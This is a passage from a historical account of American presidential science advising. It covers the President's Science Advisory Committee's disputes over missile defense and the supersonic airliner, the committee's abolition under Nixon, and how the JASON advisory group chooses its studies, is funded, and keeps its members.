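Kistiakowsky was harsher. The science office and PSAC had released some 60 public reports by 1972, and he doubted that they had contributed much to national policy in the last six or seven years. He thought the National Academy of Sciences could have written some of them. Publishing so much also exposed PSAC to criticism that gradually weakened its authority. Kistiakowsky's judgment may undervalue a report such as the one on pesticides, whose main effect was on public opinion.

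### The fight over missile defense

PSAC kept its influence over missile defense for almost ten years. During the 1960 campaign, Kennedy had attacked Eisenhower for not deploying an antiballistic missile system, meant to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. After he took office, his science advisers quickly convinced him that the technology was still inadequate.

Johnson was under more pressure. In 1967 the Joint Chiefs of Staff campaigned openly for a missile defense system. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, opposed one and brought all the past and present presidential science advisers and directors of defense research to see the president. Only the current director, John Foster, did not argue against deployment. Johnson "was not impressed", Primack and von Hippel write. On 14 September Nixon threatened to make missile defense an issue in the 1968 election. Four days later McNamara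 announced a "light" system against China.

McNamara named seven scientists in his speech and correctly said that they had unanimously advised against a system to protect the population from a Soviet attack. He did not mention that all of them except Foster also opposed the system he was announcing, which was meant to defend against a Chinese attack.

Having lost the argument inside the government, some of the scientists now made it publicly. In March 1968 Bethe and Garwin published an article in *Scientific American* that explained how an attacker could defeat a missile defense. Garwin describes it in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* as a public, physics-based summary of their work on PSAC panels. A year later Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and Herbert York testified against the system before a Senate subcommittee. They argued that even Chinese missiles could get through it, and that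 it might start a new arms race with the Soviet Union.

Nixon went ahead in March 1969 with much the same system. He renamed it Safeguard and moved the missiles away from cities, where residents had objected to nuclear weapons nearby. His officials then spent more than a year trying to show that independent scientists agreed with them.

When senators asked for names, Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, gave them eight, and three of those people testified. Two of them, Teller and the physicist Eugene Wigner, supported Safeguard as a step toward a much larger system, which Nixon had said he did not want. The third, PSAC member Gordon MacDonald, favored only a very limited deployment while engineers developed something better. Almost every other PSAC member thought Safeguard pointless, but the White House had asked them to keep their views confidential.

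David Packard, Laird's deputy, told the senators that he had consulted Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist and former chairman of PSAC's panel on strategic weapons. Two days later, Panofsky told them that he and Packard had run into each other at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought Safeguard unwise. The Pentagon's list of people it had consulted also included all of PSAC, but the Pentagon had consulted the committee three days after Nixon announced his decision.

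In 1970 Foster told the senators that an expert committee had found that the equipment would "do the job that the Department of Defense wants to do". Two of the committee's members, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote that it had reached no such conclusion. Both had chaired PSAC's strategic weapons panel. Goldberger testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from any direction. The Pentagon released the committee's report a month later. The committee believed a more cost-effective system could defend American missile bases, and its members had not agreed whether Safeguard would work against China.

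The opponents still lost this dispute. The Senate had approved the first two sites in 1969, when the vice president broke a tie.

### The supersonic airliner and the Garwin report

The opponents of the supersonic airliner succeeded. When Kennedy committed the government to developing the aircraft in 1963, he said that technical failure, poor economics or intolerable sonic booms could justify stopping. By 1969 Boeing had abandoned its original design, and the planned weight had grown from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds. The expected boom was worse than the level that Kennedy's proposal had compared to "close range thunder or explosion".

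Nixon ordered two reviews after he took office. Panels of officials from several departments carried out one and were very critical. Lee DuBridge, the new science adviser, asked Garwin to chair a group of outside experts for the other. The group recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support, in a report that the Federation of American Scientists' list of Garwin's papers dates to 30 March 1969. On 23 September Nixon announced that he would continue the program, because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

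DuBridge had also advised against the airliner in March 1969. A year later he wrote that he shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the remaining problems. He told a congressman, "I am a soldier." He also told Henry Reuss, the congressman who was trying to obtain the Garwin report, that it would be unfortunate to give the impression that the report was "highly critical".

Garwin took a different view of his duty and testified before several congressional committees, which had invited him after DuBridge mentioned the report in public. Because the report was still secret, he based his case on the contract. He showed that each time Boeing failed to meet the specifications, the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversaw the program, had accepted a worse aircraft. He also said that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together.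 He was comparing its expected 125 decibels with the limit of 108 for ordinary jets, and a difference of 17 decibels means about fifty times as much sound energy. The arithmetic was correct and the comparison was persuasive, but people would have perceived the aircraft as only roughly three times as noisy.

In 1969 Congress voted for the program by wide margins, even though Reuss had by then obtained the other review. A national campaign made the difference in 1970. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, had started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time using only public information. By 1970 the airliner was an election issue in many states. That year the House approved the money by 176 votes to 172, and in December the Senate rejected it by 52 to 41. Congress ended the program about four months later, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion.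 Primack and von Hippel call Shurcliff perhaps the most effective of the scientists in the campaign, but they think expert testimony such as Garwin's, on the aircraft's technical and economic weaknesses, clinched the case.

Rigden partly blames PSAC's abolition on its chairman, who he mistakenly says publicly denounced the airliner. DuBridge, the chairman, defended the airliner, and so did his successor, Edward David, who with 34 scientists and engineers issued a statement criticizing the Senate's vote. Rigden probably means Garwin, an ordinary PSAC member who chaired the airliner panel.

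Two environmentalists, Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, sued for the Garwin report under the Freedom of Information Act. A district court dismissed the case because it considered the report a presidential document, but an appeals court reversed the dismissal in *Soucie v. David* on 13 April 1971. Chief Judge Bazelon reasoned that an office that only advised the president might count as part of his staff. But the Office of Science and Technology also had to evaluate federal programs, which made it an agency and the report an agency record. The law allowed an agency to withhold advice and opinions but usually not facts, so the district court would have to review the report and decide what the public could see.

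The government released the report that August, which made the case moot, according to ELR's *Garwin Report Release Moots Soucie v. David* (1971). Congress had already voted to stop the airliner, but the ruling meant that future advisers could not count on keeping the factual parts of their reports secret.

### How the committee ended

In the fall of 1972, PSAC met to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late and saw the members leaving. The physicist Luis Alvarez told him, "We've been fired." Stever recounts this in *Tumult*, a chapter of his memoir.

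David resigned as science adviser on 3 January 1973. Nine days later George Shultz, the secretary of the treasury, told Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, that the Office of Science and Technology would close and that the foundation would take over many of its functions. Stever said that the government still needed something like PSAC, but Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, had already ruled it out. Nixon published the plan on 26 January. Defense and security questions went to the staff of the National Security Council and to the Defense Department.

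Congress had 60 days to object to the plan. Committees of both houses reviewed it briefly and took no action (House Committee on Science and Astronautics, *Federal Policy, Plans and Organization for Science and Technology*, 1974). The plan took effect on 1 July 1973, the date PSAC officially ceased to function, according to the Nixon Library's *FG 209 President's Science Advisory Committee*.

Physics Today's *What it takes to be a presidential science adviser* presents the abolition as Nixon's response to the resignation of David, who was frustrated that the president would not listen to him. This is unlikely, because by Stever's dates the members had lost their positions months before David left.

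### Why Nixon abolished it

The usual explanation for PSAC's abolition is that the White House thought the committee disloyal, and there is good evidence for this. Stever, who dealt with Nixon's staff, says the committee's very name was "anathema" to them. Clay Whitehead, a White House official, was still complaining in August 1974 about an "academic physicist-dominated science establishment". He recommended that President Ford meet a more politically balanced group of scientists.

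But disloyalty does not explain the timing very well. Most of the damaging testimony came in 1969 and 1970, and Nixon kept the committee for two more years. Its members served four-year terms, so by the end of 1972 he had been able to replace or reappoint nearly all of them and could have kept a committee of people he trusted. Loyalty did not protect the science advisers either. DuBridge defended decisions he had advised against and lost his influence anyway. David campaigned for the airliner, but the White House ranked him below the staff who controlled the budget.

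The Vietnam War had already weakened PSAC under Johnson. Kistiakowsky says that Johnson welcomed the scientists at first, then realized that most of them disliked his escalation of the war. In Johnson's last couple of years, the science adviser and PSAC had almost no access to him. Once other officials noticed, the scientists lost influence even over matters that never reached the president. Kistiakowsky was personally involved, having worked on an electronic barrier for Vietnam and quietly given up government advising over the war. But Wiesner also told Congress that the committee's blunt judgments about Vietnam had been unwelcome. Johnson kept PSAC despite distrusting it, so the war cannot fully explain why it was abolished.

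PSAC's access to the president began to shrink under Kennedy, even though he liked his scientists. McNamara built up a large analytical staff at the Pentagon, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, hired experts on arms control. Both were forceful men who needed PSAC less than their predecessors had. Under Nixon, Henry Kissinger insisted that all technical information on national security reach the president through him. This left PSAC with civilian problems, over which it had always had less influence.

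The committee's membership had also changed. The first members were mostly physical scientists who had worked together during the war, and they could all debate almost any subject that came up. From 1959 the committee deliberately recruited younger people, along with doctors, social scientists and industrialists. Kistiakowsky thought this was unfortunate, because only a few members now understood any given subject and the rest had little to contribute. His account is somewhat nostalgic, since a committee of wartime physicists would have been poorly suited to advise on pesticides or health care.

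Nixon's officials also argued that the agencies no longer needed outside help. John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest aides, reportedly said he needed only facts from the scientists, not policy advice. In a September 1974 memo, Ash advised President Ford against restoring a White House science office, partly because departments had become better at providing technical advice. He also thought such an office would represent scientists' interests. Ash had helped to abolish the previous office, so he may have been justifying that decision after the fact.

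The agencies did have more experts, and PSAC itself had pressed for many of those appointments. But Wiesner and Kistiakowsky replied that an agency's experts, however good, tend to defend its programs. Kistiakowsky's example was Nixon's $10 billion plan for energy independence. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission directed it, and more than half the money was to go to the commission's own projects.

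The evidence suggests that the White House wanted to abolish PSAC because of the public disputes, and that the committee's loss of access made this easy. Nixon had just won re-election by a landslide and was reorganizing his staff. His reorganization plan also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, though neither had campaigned against him. By then PSAC had few defenders in the government, and Congress did not try to save it.

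### May a confidential adviser oppose the president?

Most of the scientists who testified had already left PSAC or spoke as private citizens, but people still listened to them because they had seen the secret information and had advised presidents.

In a separate opinion in *Soucie v. David*, Judge Wilkey argued that officials are entitled to private advice because people who fear disclosure will be less frank. The president answers to the public for the decision, whether the advice was good or bad. Kistiakowsky came to a similar conclusion, although he had testified against missile defense after leaving the White House. He found it "difficult to see" how someone with privileged access to the president could publicly oppose policies the president had already chosen. A president who expects his advisers to object publicly will probably stop asking for their advice.

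Primack and von Hippel accept that advisers should protect military secrets but reject the rest of this argument. They point out that officials quoted their advisers when it suited them. The White House let MacDonald testify for missile defense while asking his colleagues to keep quiet. Foster cited a committee's conclusions but kept its report secret. In such cases confidentiality protects an official's version of the advice, which only the adviser can correct. They add that scientists had hardly discussed these questions among themselves, so new advisers tended to adopt the "code of confidentiality and team spirit" of the officials around them.

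The two sides disagree more about recommendations than about facts. Bazelon's ruling protected recommendations but not facts, and Garwin stayed fairly close to this distinction when he testified about Boeing's contract and the noise. But he also made his opposition public, lobbied individual members of Congress and appeared on television, so nobody could have doubted what he had told the president.

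Drell and Goldberger have the strongest defense, because Foster had misrepresented a report that they had helped to write. If they had said nothing, the senators would have voted on false information. Garwin's actions are harder to defend. DuBridge had misled Reuss about the report, but Garwin went beyond correcting the record and tried to defeat a program that the president had decided to continue. This may well have benefited the country, but it probably did PSAC some harm.

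As a solution, Kistiakowsky proposed that full-time advisers work for the president and stay out of public disputes. Each would consult a group of part-time outsiders, who would not count as presidential advisers and so could say what they liked in public as long as they kept privileged information confidential. But the outsiders would also be one step further from the president, the position that had made the 1951 committee so weak.

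### A science office returns

Stever became science adviser in July 1973 while still running the National Science Foundation. He reported through Shultz, whose main job was at the Treasury. The White House at first gave Stever no part in defense matters, but changed its mind after scientists complained. Killian still considered the arrangement "inherently unsatisfactory", partly because each of Stever's two jobs was enough for one person. In June 1974 Killian presented a National Academy of Sciences proposal for a council of at least three full-time members in the president's executive office.

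Ford became president that August. Ash recommended keeping Stever's arrangement and giving it a more visible connection to the White House. Ford chose instead to restore a separate office through legislation. On 11 May 1976 he signed the act that created the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

The Senate has to confirm the office's director, and Congress can require the director to testify. The Congressional Research Service explains that a president can also appoint the same person as a personal assistant, who may decline to testify. Wiesner had much the same double role in 1962. Under the act, a president can no longer abolish the office without Congress. The act did not give the same protection to a part-time committee like PSAC. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which later took on PSAC's role, rests on an executive order, and a president can let it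 lapse.

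## How does JASON turn a government question into a report?

JASON took the place of a permanent laboratory whose intended directors turned down the job. In December 1957, two months after Sputnik, the Princeton physicist John Wheeler wrote to Killian, Rabi and other members of PSAC, arguing that ARPA, the Pentagon's new research agency, needed a large laboratory of its own, as the Atomic Energy Commission had Los Alamos. Two Princeton colleagues, the physicist Eugene Wigner and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, had pressed him to do something about Sputnik. Thirty years later the historian Aaserud (1988), in *John Wheeler*, went through the letters with him. In Wheeler's full plan, from January 1958, a central laboratory would start new ideas and specialized laboratories would develop them.

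### Project 137

Project 137 tested the idea in the summer of 1958. For three weeks, 22 scientists heard about military problems and proposed solutions. Wheeler could not remember whether he or Killian had first suggested a summer study. According to a June 1958 record from the board of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the nonprofit that later hosted JASON, the suggestion came from Wheeler, Wigner and Morgenstern, who had asked the Pentagon to thoroughly brief a group of scientists not yet working on military problems.

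The participants relied on friends in the defense establishment to find people who would brief them. Wheeler gave the most credit to Albert Hill, who had been at Hartwell. The participants all had top-secret clearances, but one official still tried to put them off by politely saying that a subject would not interest them.

The most ambitious proposal came from Nicholas Christofilos, a Greek-American physicist. He wanted to send messages to submerged submarines with extremely long radio waves, using buried wires as the antenna. Wheeler put the cost in the billion-dollar range. According to *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011), the Navy was still asking JASON about such waves in the 1970s and early 1980s.

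Wheeler presented the group's 22 proposals to the secretary of defense, then spent several weeks at the Pentagon writing them up, mostly alone. The idea of a laboratory remained after the trial. A page that seems to come from the report suggests that ARPA might let such a center grow into a permanent research institute.

### Why the laboratory lost

By the fall of 1958 the laboratory had powerful supporters, including Killian and Herbert York, then at ARPA, who presented the idea to IDA's trustees in October. The laboratory would have been in Princeton, next to a new center for research on codes, and its supporters wanted Wheeler to run it.

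Wheeler had already given up his own research twice, for the wartime reactor project and for the hydrogen bomb, and he expected this job to take even longer. He told Aaserud that he had almost wished a car would run him over and break his leg so that he would not have to decide. He turned the job down, as did Goldberger, who had taken part in Project 137.

Wheeler thought that the armed services, which had their own laboratories, would have resented a rival laboratory but had no reason to object to more people. David Katcher, JASON's first executive secretary, told Aaserud (1986, *Interview of David Katcher*) that he considered it practically impossible to get most of the physicists to leave their research for two years. He also suspected that they would have run out of ideas if they did defense work full-time, which would have made them less useful to the government too.

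These recollections date from about thirty years later, and Wheeler admitted that he no longer knew how the laboratory had turned into a summer study. But they fit the order of events. The laboratory had official support and a possible site but failed for lack of a director. The summer group won because the people the government wanted were willing to join it. There is little sign that anyone first compared the quality of the advice the two would give.

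In the summer of 1959, Goldberger, Kenneth Watson and Keith Brueckner, all veterans of Project 137, decided at Los Alamos to make the summer study permanent. Over the winter they worked out the arrangements with Marvin Stern, a mathematician in the aerospace industry, and Charles Townes, the physicist who had just become IDA's vice president. ARPA funded the venture. About 20 physicists, most of them theorists, met in January 1960. The Pentagon had called it Project Sunrise until Goldberger's wife, Mildred, suggested JASON.

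IDA suited the physicists because it could hire people for short periods without civil service procedures and had something of a university atmosphere. Townes was determined to keep the administration out of the members' way. For about six months he edited every letter Katcher wrote, even trivial ones, until Katcher learned the right tone.

### How a question becomes a study

In the early years, members had no formal assignments. Some problems came from the military, some from Katcher's conversations at IDA, and some from members' own reading. Members asked first whether a problem was interesting and only then whether the answer might be useful. Defense officials seldom knew what a theoretical physicist could do for them, so Katcher suspected that most of the work came through physicists on PSAC, who knew both the government's problems and JASON's abilities.

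Today sponsors order studies and pay for each one. Gerald Joyce, a biochemist who was about to head JASON, told Finkbeiner in 2011 that the group worked on "billable hours" and that its budget was the sum of its studies. It then had five to ten sponsors a year and more requests than it could accept.

JASON's leaders meet sponsors in the spring to agree on the questions. Each question has to be specific and answerable with equations and arguments from basic science. In the 1960s, for example, ARPA wanted to know whether a satellite could detect the heat of a missile launch. Sponsors have also asked for help understanding insurgents and terrorists, but the members do not think they can do useful work in social science.

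Zacharias would have wanted broader questions. Lexington's question, whether a nuclear-powered aircraft could fly, was specific and technical enough to meet JASON's rules. JASON can guard against badly chosen questions by negotiating with the sponsor. Joyce described working with the sponsor "to find the right study", and a group with too many requests can turn down a bad question. But a sponsor that wants a narrow answer can still ask for one.

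Once the two sides agree, the host organization writes a proposal and the agency places an order. The members then spend about six weeks together in La Jolla, a coastal district of San Diego. According to SNAC's *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, they work on the premises of General Atomics, a defense and energy contractor, in what they call grubby little offices.

Each study starts with briefings from the sponsor's experts, and Jasons are impatient listeners. Katcher remembered a visit that the oceanographer Walter Munk led to a Navy laboratory. When an officer began to explain the Navy's organization chart, Munk asked him to skip it. This caused a panic because the Navy had scheduled the day tightly, and all the later speakers now had to appear two hours early.

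Most of the work in Katcher's time was collaborative, and he thought pairs worked best. Every member received every report, so anyone could join a study or find fault with it. Members still criticize one another's drafts in person over the summer. This criticism has to substitute for much of peer review, since a sponsor cannot send a secret report to outside referees. Because it happens in person, members dislike it when colleagues come for only four days a week or skip a summer.

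Finished reports are due by 1 October. The first Jasons were reluctant to write anything for nonspecialists, so Katcher wrote the summaries for the military. He understood what had gone into a study and what had come out, but not always how the members had got from one to the other. They returned his drafts with so few corrections that he doubted they had read them closely.

Six weeks is too short by Marvin and Weyl's standards, but it is enough for JASON because the same members keep returning. By 2011 Joyce had belonged for 14 years, which was still below the median length of membership. Members do not need a month to get acquainted because they have argued with one another for years, often about the same sponsor's programs.

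### Three unusual rules

JASON's members choose new members through a steering committee, and people can stay as long as they like unless the leadership asks them to leave. From the start, officials complained that the group selected itself and said it should have fixed terms and rotation. Katcher thought this did not matter as long as the work was useful. In the closest equivalents to JASON, such as Britain's Blackett Group, sponsors help pick the members and usually replace them after a few years. A sponsor of JASON cannot add a sympathetic member, and when DARPA tried to name three members, the dispute ended their relationship. The drawback is that nobody outside the group can correct its blind spots.

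The second rule is that JASON does not advise on policy. It may tell a sponsor whether a detector can distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, but not whether to sign a treaty. The rule makes it easier for people with very different politics to work together. Katcher recalled that members' views influenced which subjects they picked but never the work itself.

The line is less clear in practice, because telling an agency that a weapon it favors cannot work is close to telling it to stop work on it. In the 1960s, wider questions of strategy mostly went to PSAC, which included several Jasons, so the same physicist could answer a technical question in the summer and give the president an opinion in the fall. JASON has had no comparable partner since 1973.

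The third rule is that the report belongs to the sponsor, which decides who else may read it. Before the NNSA tried to keep an unclassified study from the public, the Agriculture Department had refused to release one it sponsored in 2016 on new ways to evaluate crop production (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The department's lawyers relied on the exemption that protects advice given to officials before they make a decision. As in the Garwin case, that exemption does not normally cover facts, and a study of crop measurement probably contains many. An appeal was pending in April 2019.

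Sponsors' control over the release of reports has some advantages. Officials told Finkbeiner that they asked JASON only when they really wanted the answer, and they might ask less often if a damning report automatically became public. But an official who dislikes the answer can shelve the report, and members who have agreed to secrecy can do little about it.

### One host and one contract

JASON has no laboratories or permanent offices of its own and depends on its host for almost everything except the science. According to SNAC, IDA was the host until 1972, SRI from 1973 to 1982, and MITRE from 1983. MITRE is a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government.

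In May 2026 the Pentagon published a notice about the next contract, under which a host would arrange at least four meetings a year, book the members' travel, manage the money and coordinate the final reports, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026) also lists handling security clearances and secret documents and maintaining a specially protected facility for intelligence work. These services are much of what makes part-time advising possible, because a professor who comes for six weeks could not easily obtain a secure room and computer alone.

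The Pentagon planned to consider only federally funded research centers and university-affiliated ones, because it wanted unbiased research. This keeps out ordinary contractors, which might want to sell the government the technology JASON is judging.

The contract is an umbrella agreement. The government settles the terms, the host and a maximum value once, then orders each study separately. Agencies outside the Pentagon can use it, so a department with one technical question need not negotiate its own contract or find scientists with clearances.

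The current type of agreement dates from February 2021, when MITRE won a contract worth up to $46,980,753. According to the announcement in Defense Daily, the contract committed no money until agencies placed orders. The Pentagon had invited competing bids, but HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010* records only one. By March 2026 the government had committed about $46.0 million, or 98 percent of the maximum, to work that included studies of space systems, unusual sensors and plutonium aging. The ordering period ended on 27 August 2026, after an extension of about five months.

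Orders can outlast the agreement. One from March 2026 provides up to $7.0 million for a year of program management, through February 2027 (HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026)).

Earlier sums were smaller. In 2002 JASON received $1.5 million a year from the Defense Department and $2.25 million from the Energy Department and other agencies, according to the Nautilus Institute. Federal Compass lists a June 2019 contract between MITRE and the Energy Department's weapons office, with a ceiling of $12 million, which appears to have supported JASON until the Pentagon's new agreement. Some contracts have been very short. In December 2013 the army announced a six-month contract with MITRE, from January to July 2014 (SAM Daily (2013)).

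A single agreement is convenient but fragile, because every sponsor depends on the office that manages it. In March 2019 the Pentagon canceled plans for a new agreement. Washington Headquarters Services told MITRE in a letter, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019), that the research office now needed only one study, too few to justify an umbrella contract. That may have been true for that office, but other agencies that wanted studies lost their usual way of ordering them.

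### What five to eight people's work can do

JASON's members do a small amount of work in total, equivalent to that of about five to eight full-time staff. If 40 to 65 members each work 30 days, they put in 1,200 to 1,950 days a year, while a full-time employee works about 240. This estimate is rough because attendance and membership vary. Members who come four days a week for six weeks work only 24 days, while the roughly 70 members in the Pentagon's 2026 notice would work 2,100 days if they all stayed for the whole summer.

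JASON has about three to four and a half times as many working days as PSAC's members spent at their regular meetings. But Hartwell's 33 members spent some eight weeks on a single subject, which comes to more than 1,300 working days even without weekends. JASON has to divide a similar number of days among all its sponsors. With ten studies, each would get 120 to 195 days, the equivalent of four to six people for the summer.

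The $46.0 million committed over five years comes to about $9.2 million a year, or $4,700 to $7,700 for each day that a member works, so the work is not especially cheap. Members' pay, which was $850 a day in 2004, is probably a fairly small part of this. The rest has to cover the host's staff, secure facilities and travel.

Four to six good scientists can do a lot in a summer if the question is whether something is physically possible. JASON once studied an electric gun that the army hoped to mount on a tank. It found that the gun could shoot farther and faster than ordinary artillery, but that making it small enough would take too many breakthroughs. One requirement that nobody could meet was enough to reach this conclusion without designing the gun. Proving that a weapon would work is much harder, since somebody has to build and test it.

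A small group of JASON members can check whether a laboratory's measurements support its conclusions, but they can seldom make the measurements themselves. JASON does occasional experiments but declines to give examples. To study a subject like the aging of plutonium, it depends on years of data from the weapons laboratories whose work it is judging. Even reviewing that research, as the Senate wanted, was too much work for one summer.

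JASON also cannot monitor a program for the rest of the year, and it does not formally track what sponsors do with its reports. A sponsor that needs a broad public review can go to the National Academy of Sciences, which prefers unclassified work but may take years to report.

IDA's full-time analysts, who worked on a problem all year, tended to think that JASON's members, who spent a few weeks on it, were superficial or careless about the facts, so Katcher spent much of his time explaining each side to the other. The analysts' objection is strongest when an answer depends on knowing how a military unit or a government program operates. It is much weaker when the answer depends on physics, which is one reason for JASON to be so particular about its questions.

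## Why did leading physicists give up their summers?

Professors do much of their own research in the summer. Finkbeiner writes that Jasons sacrificed some of their research, career and family life by spending six weeks of each summer in La Jolla. They went voluntarily, and most already had secure jobs.

Members have given many reasons, but usually long after they joined. Oral histories such as Aaserud's *Interview of Charles Schwartz* (1987) and *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler* (1987) date from about 25 years after JASON began. Schwartz attended one summer program in 1962 and later became a critic. Blankenbecler was a member for several years and left over the Vietnam War.

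Finkbeiner interviewed 36 Jasons for her 2006 book, some anonymously. They were about a third of the 100 or so members in JASON's history, according to Times Higher Education's *Fairweather fixers of US war machine* (2006). *The Secret History of the JASONs* (Aftergood, 2006) gives the share as "roughly half of the membership", which may leave out members who had died. According to Physics Today's *The Jasons*, a review of the book, members were not eager to talk, and Finkbeiner left some stories incomplete out of respect for their wishes. Most people in both sets of interviews had stayed in JASON for years, so they had presumably found it worthwhile.

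### Duty and fear of war

One of the few statements from the time about why physicists took part comes from Project Troy, a 1950 summer study at MIT that brought together physical and social scientists. The State Department wanted to learn more about societies in the Soviet bloc and to get American ideas across to them, which meant finding ways around Soviet jamming of broadcasts. When the Harvard physicist Edward Purcell agreed to be deputy director, he wrote that he would prefer a minor part in "so important an experiment" to a major one in any other project he could think of.

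People tend to sound enthusiastic when they accept an appointment, but Purcell at least wrote this before he knew how the study would turn out. According to Holbrow, the study led to a center for international studies at MIT, a government information and exchange program, and CIA money for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an anticommunist organization of intellectuals.

Blankenbecler was a young physicist at Princeton when he joined JASON in about 1961. He told Aaserud that he had joined because he considered himself very patriotic, though by 1987 he thought this rather naive. He readily admitted that he had taken an earlier job, studying shock waves as a graduate student, for the money.

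Scientists who joined out of a sense of duty could stay for other reasons. Bridger quotes the memoir of Victor Weisskopf, a refugee physicist who joined the wartime atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb and felt grateful to the country that had taken him in. At first he secretly hoped the bomb would prove impossible. As he became absorbed in the daily work, his misgivings faded, and when Germany surrendered, it did not occur to him to leave. JASON's members were under much less pressure, but many also returned for years, and their reasons for joining may not explain why.

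### Hard problems

Jasons could choose among the problems on offer, and many wanted something new. Blankenbecler followed a rule he had heard from Eugene Wigner, that a physicist should accept consulting money only for work he would never do as part of his academic research, because otherwise he was cheating somebody. Blankenbecler therefore avoided his own field and worked mainly on missile defense. He also spent part of a summer or two on sonar, which he found the most interesting because it involved more physics. Some members did the same work at JASON as in their regular research, and Blankenbecler doubted that even Wigner always kept to the rule.

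In *Ann Finkbeiner's "The Jasons"* (Edelstein, 2007), an online discussion of her book, Finkbeiner says that specializing was not "nearly as much fun as taking on all comers". Members compared JASON to being back in graduate school. A Jason could try a new subject for six weeks and then go home, without risking years of work as a professor who changes fields normally does.

### The company

The psychologist Jerome Bruner wrote years later that Project Troy was "the best club I ever belonged to". Jasons talked about their group in much the same way. Times Higher Education's reviewer concluded from Finkbeiner's interviews that members most enjoyed one another's company.

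Jasons worked in unusually accomplished company. Of the roughly 100 people who had been members by 2007, 42 had been elected to the National Academy of Sciences and 11 had won Nobel Prizes. Finkbeiner repeats a typical story about the physicist Freeman Dyson, in which someone poses a mathematical problem, Dyson answers at once, and the others go home, think for hours and still do not understand his answer.

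The best evidence for this motive comes from the secret minutes of a 1967 JASON seminar, where members discussed whether to start a similar group for social scientists. Murray Gell-Mann listed the new group's likely attractions as congenial company, money and interesting problems. He was talking to colleagues and had no reason to impress the public. He did not mention duty, although he may have taken it for granted or thought it would not appeal to social scientists. Student activists obtained the minutes, and Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA), a group of antiwar scientists, reprinted parts of them in its Berkeley booklet *Science Against the People* (1972).

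### A say in arms control

Many physicists wanted to limit the weapons their profession had created, which had already drawn some of them to the summer studies of the 1950s. Holbrow gives the example of Charles Lauritsen, who feared that an all-or-nothing strategy could corner a president into starting a nuclear war. Finkbeiner thinks the first Jasons were "hell-bent on controlling the bombs" and wanted to be where the people ordering the bombs would listen to them. She is less sure that they would have admitted to feeling guilty.

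SESPA interviewed several Jasons in 1972. Kenneth Watson and Charles Townes rejected the summaries of their conversations as misleading. The summaries of Donald Glaser's and Marvin Goldberger's interviews are more reliable, because both men saw drafts and SESPA included some of their corrections.

Glaser, a Nobel Prize winner who joined around 1960, said that the Pentagon often proposed large new weapons that would waste money or speed up the arms race, and that JASON could hope to argue against them. But he also said, "Smart scientists make better weapons than dumb ones." He easily combined the two aims because he thought the military had a legitimate job and should do it well.

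JASON gave Blankenbecler a chance to work on arms control outdoors. The United States had insisted for about twenty years that a ban on nuclear tests would require on-site inspections, but nobody had tried an inspection. In the 1960s the government staged an exercise in the desert near the Four Corners, where Utah, Colorado, Arizona and New Mexico meet. One team hid clues over a large area, including a buried tank that slowly released radioactive gas, and another team had to find them. Blankenbecler went as an observer, partly because he was a mountaineer and knew how to camp. The exercise worked fairly well until a helicopter crash killed a geologist and ended it.

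Members were much less certain that they had any influence. Blankenbecler recalled that they were pleased when Robert McNamara decided against using a missile defense to protect American missiles, but doubted their work had much to do with it. Goldberger told SESPA that JASON's advice was "a one percent effect". Even that much influence might have seemed worth a summer when the weapon could kill millions.

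### Standing and contacts

The inspection exercise led to a place for Blankenbecler on an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency panel chaired by Wolfgang Panofsky. The panel concluded that cheating on a test ban was impossible. Blankenbecler thought this was wrong, and he later regretted that leaving government work had kept him from pursuing the question. Still, a few years in JASON had brought him into the center of a national debate while he was in his early thirties.

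People usually got into JASON through someone they knew. Goldberger invited Blankenbecler after they had worked together at Princeton. Watson recruited Glaser to JASON and invited Schwartz to the 1962 program, a six-week session in Washington for a couple of dozen promising young physicists, who thought of it as a junior JASON. Watson also ran the air force research contract that supported Schwartz's graduate students. Schwartz did not mention feeling any pressure to accept, but young physicists had good reason to please a senior colleague in that position.

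This work brought less prestige in the universities. Finkbeiner, who is married to an academic physicist, says the profession's unwritten rules are to do pure research, keep it open and stay away from military applications. Schwartz had absorbed the same attitudes. When Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, wrote to him about a job, he looked into the job and threw the letter away. Yet he found the invitation to Washington glamorous. Eminent colleagues had chosen him, and he could return to Berkeley after six weeks. The part-time arrangement attracted people who would have considered a career in weapons work beneath them.

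### What the pay shows

At the 2004 rate of $850 a day, a Jason who worked 30 days earned $25,500. Finkbeiner writes that members could have made ten times as much consulting for industry. The rate was $900 in 2006 and reportedly $1,200 in 2019. The 2004 rate equals about $1,150 in 2019 dollars, so members' pay hardly rose in real terms.

A physicist who cared only about money would therefore have gone elsewhere. But the pay came on top of a university salary, and $25,500 was a useful addition for most professors. The comparison with industry may also exaggerate what members gave up, because some theorists would have struggled to find 30 days of consulting a year at $8,500 a day, and those who could were free to consult during the rest of the year.

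The financial gain from JASON could be quite small for a professor with a good grant, who might have been paid for the summer even without joining. Schwartz's air force contract, for example, included a summer salary for his own research.

Accounts differ on how much the money mattered. Blankenbecler said it was more trouble than it was worth. Glaser mentioned as an advantage that IDA, JASON's first host, could pay higher fees than the government was allowed to pay directly. According to Times Higher Education, most Jasons joined partly for the extra money and partly out of patriotism. The pay probably made it easier for members to justify the summer to their families, but it cannot explain why they chose JASON over better-paid work.

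### What members learned from secrets

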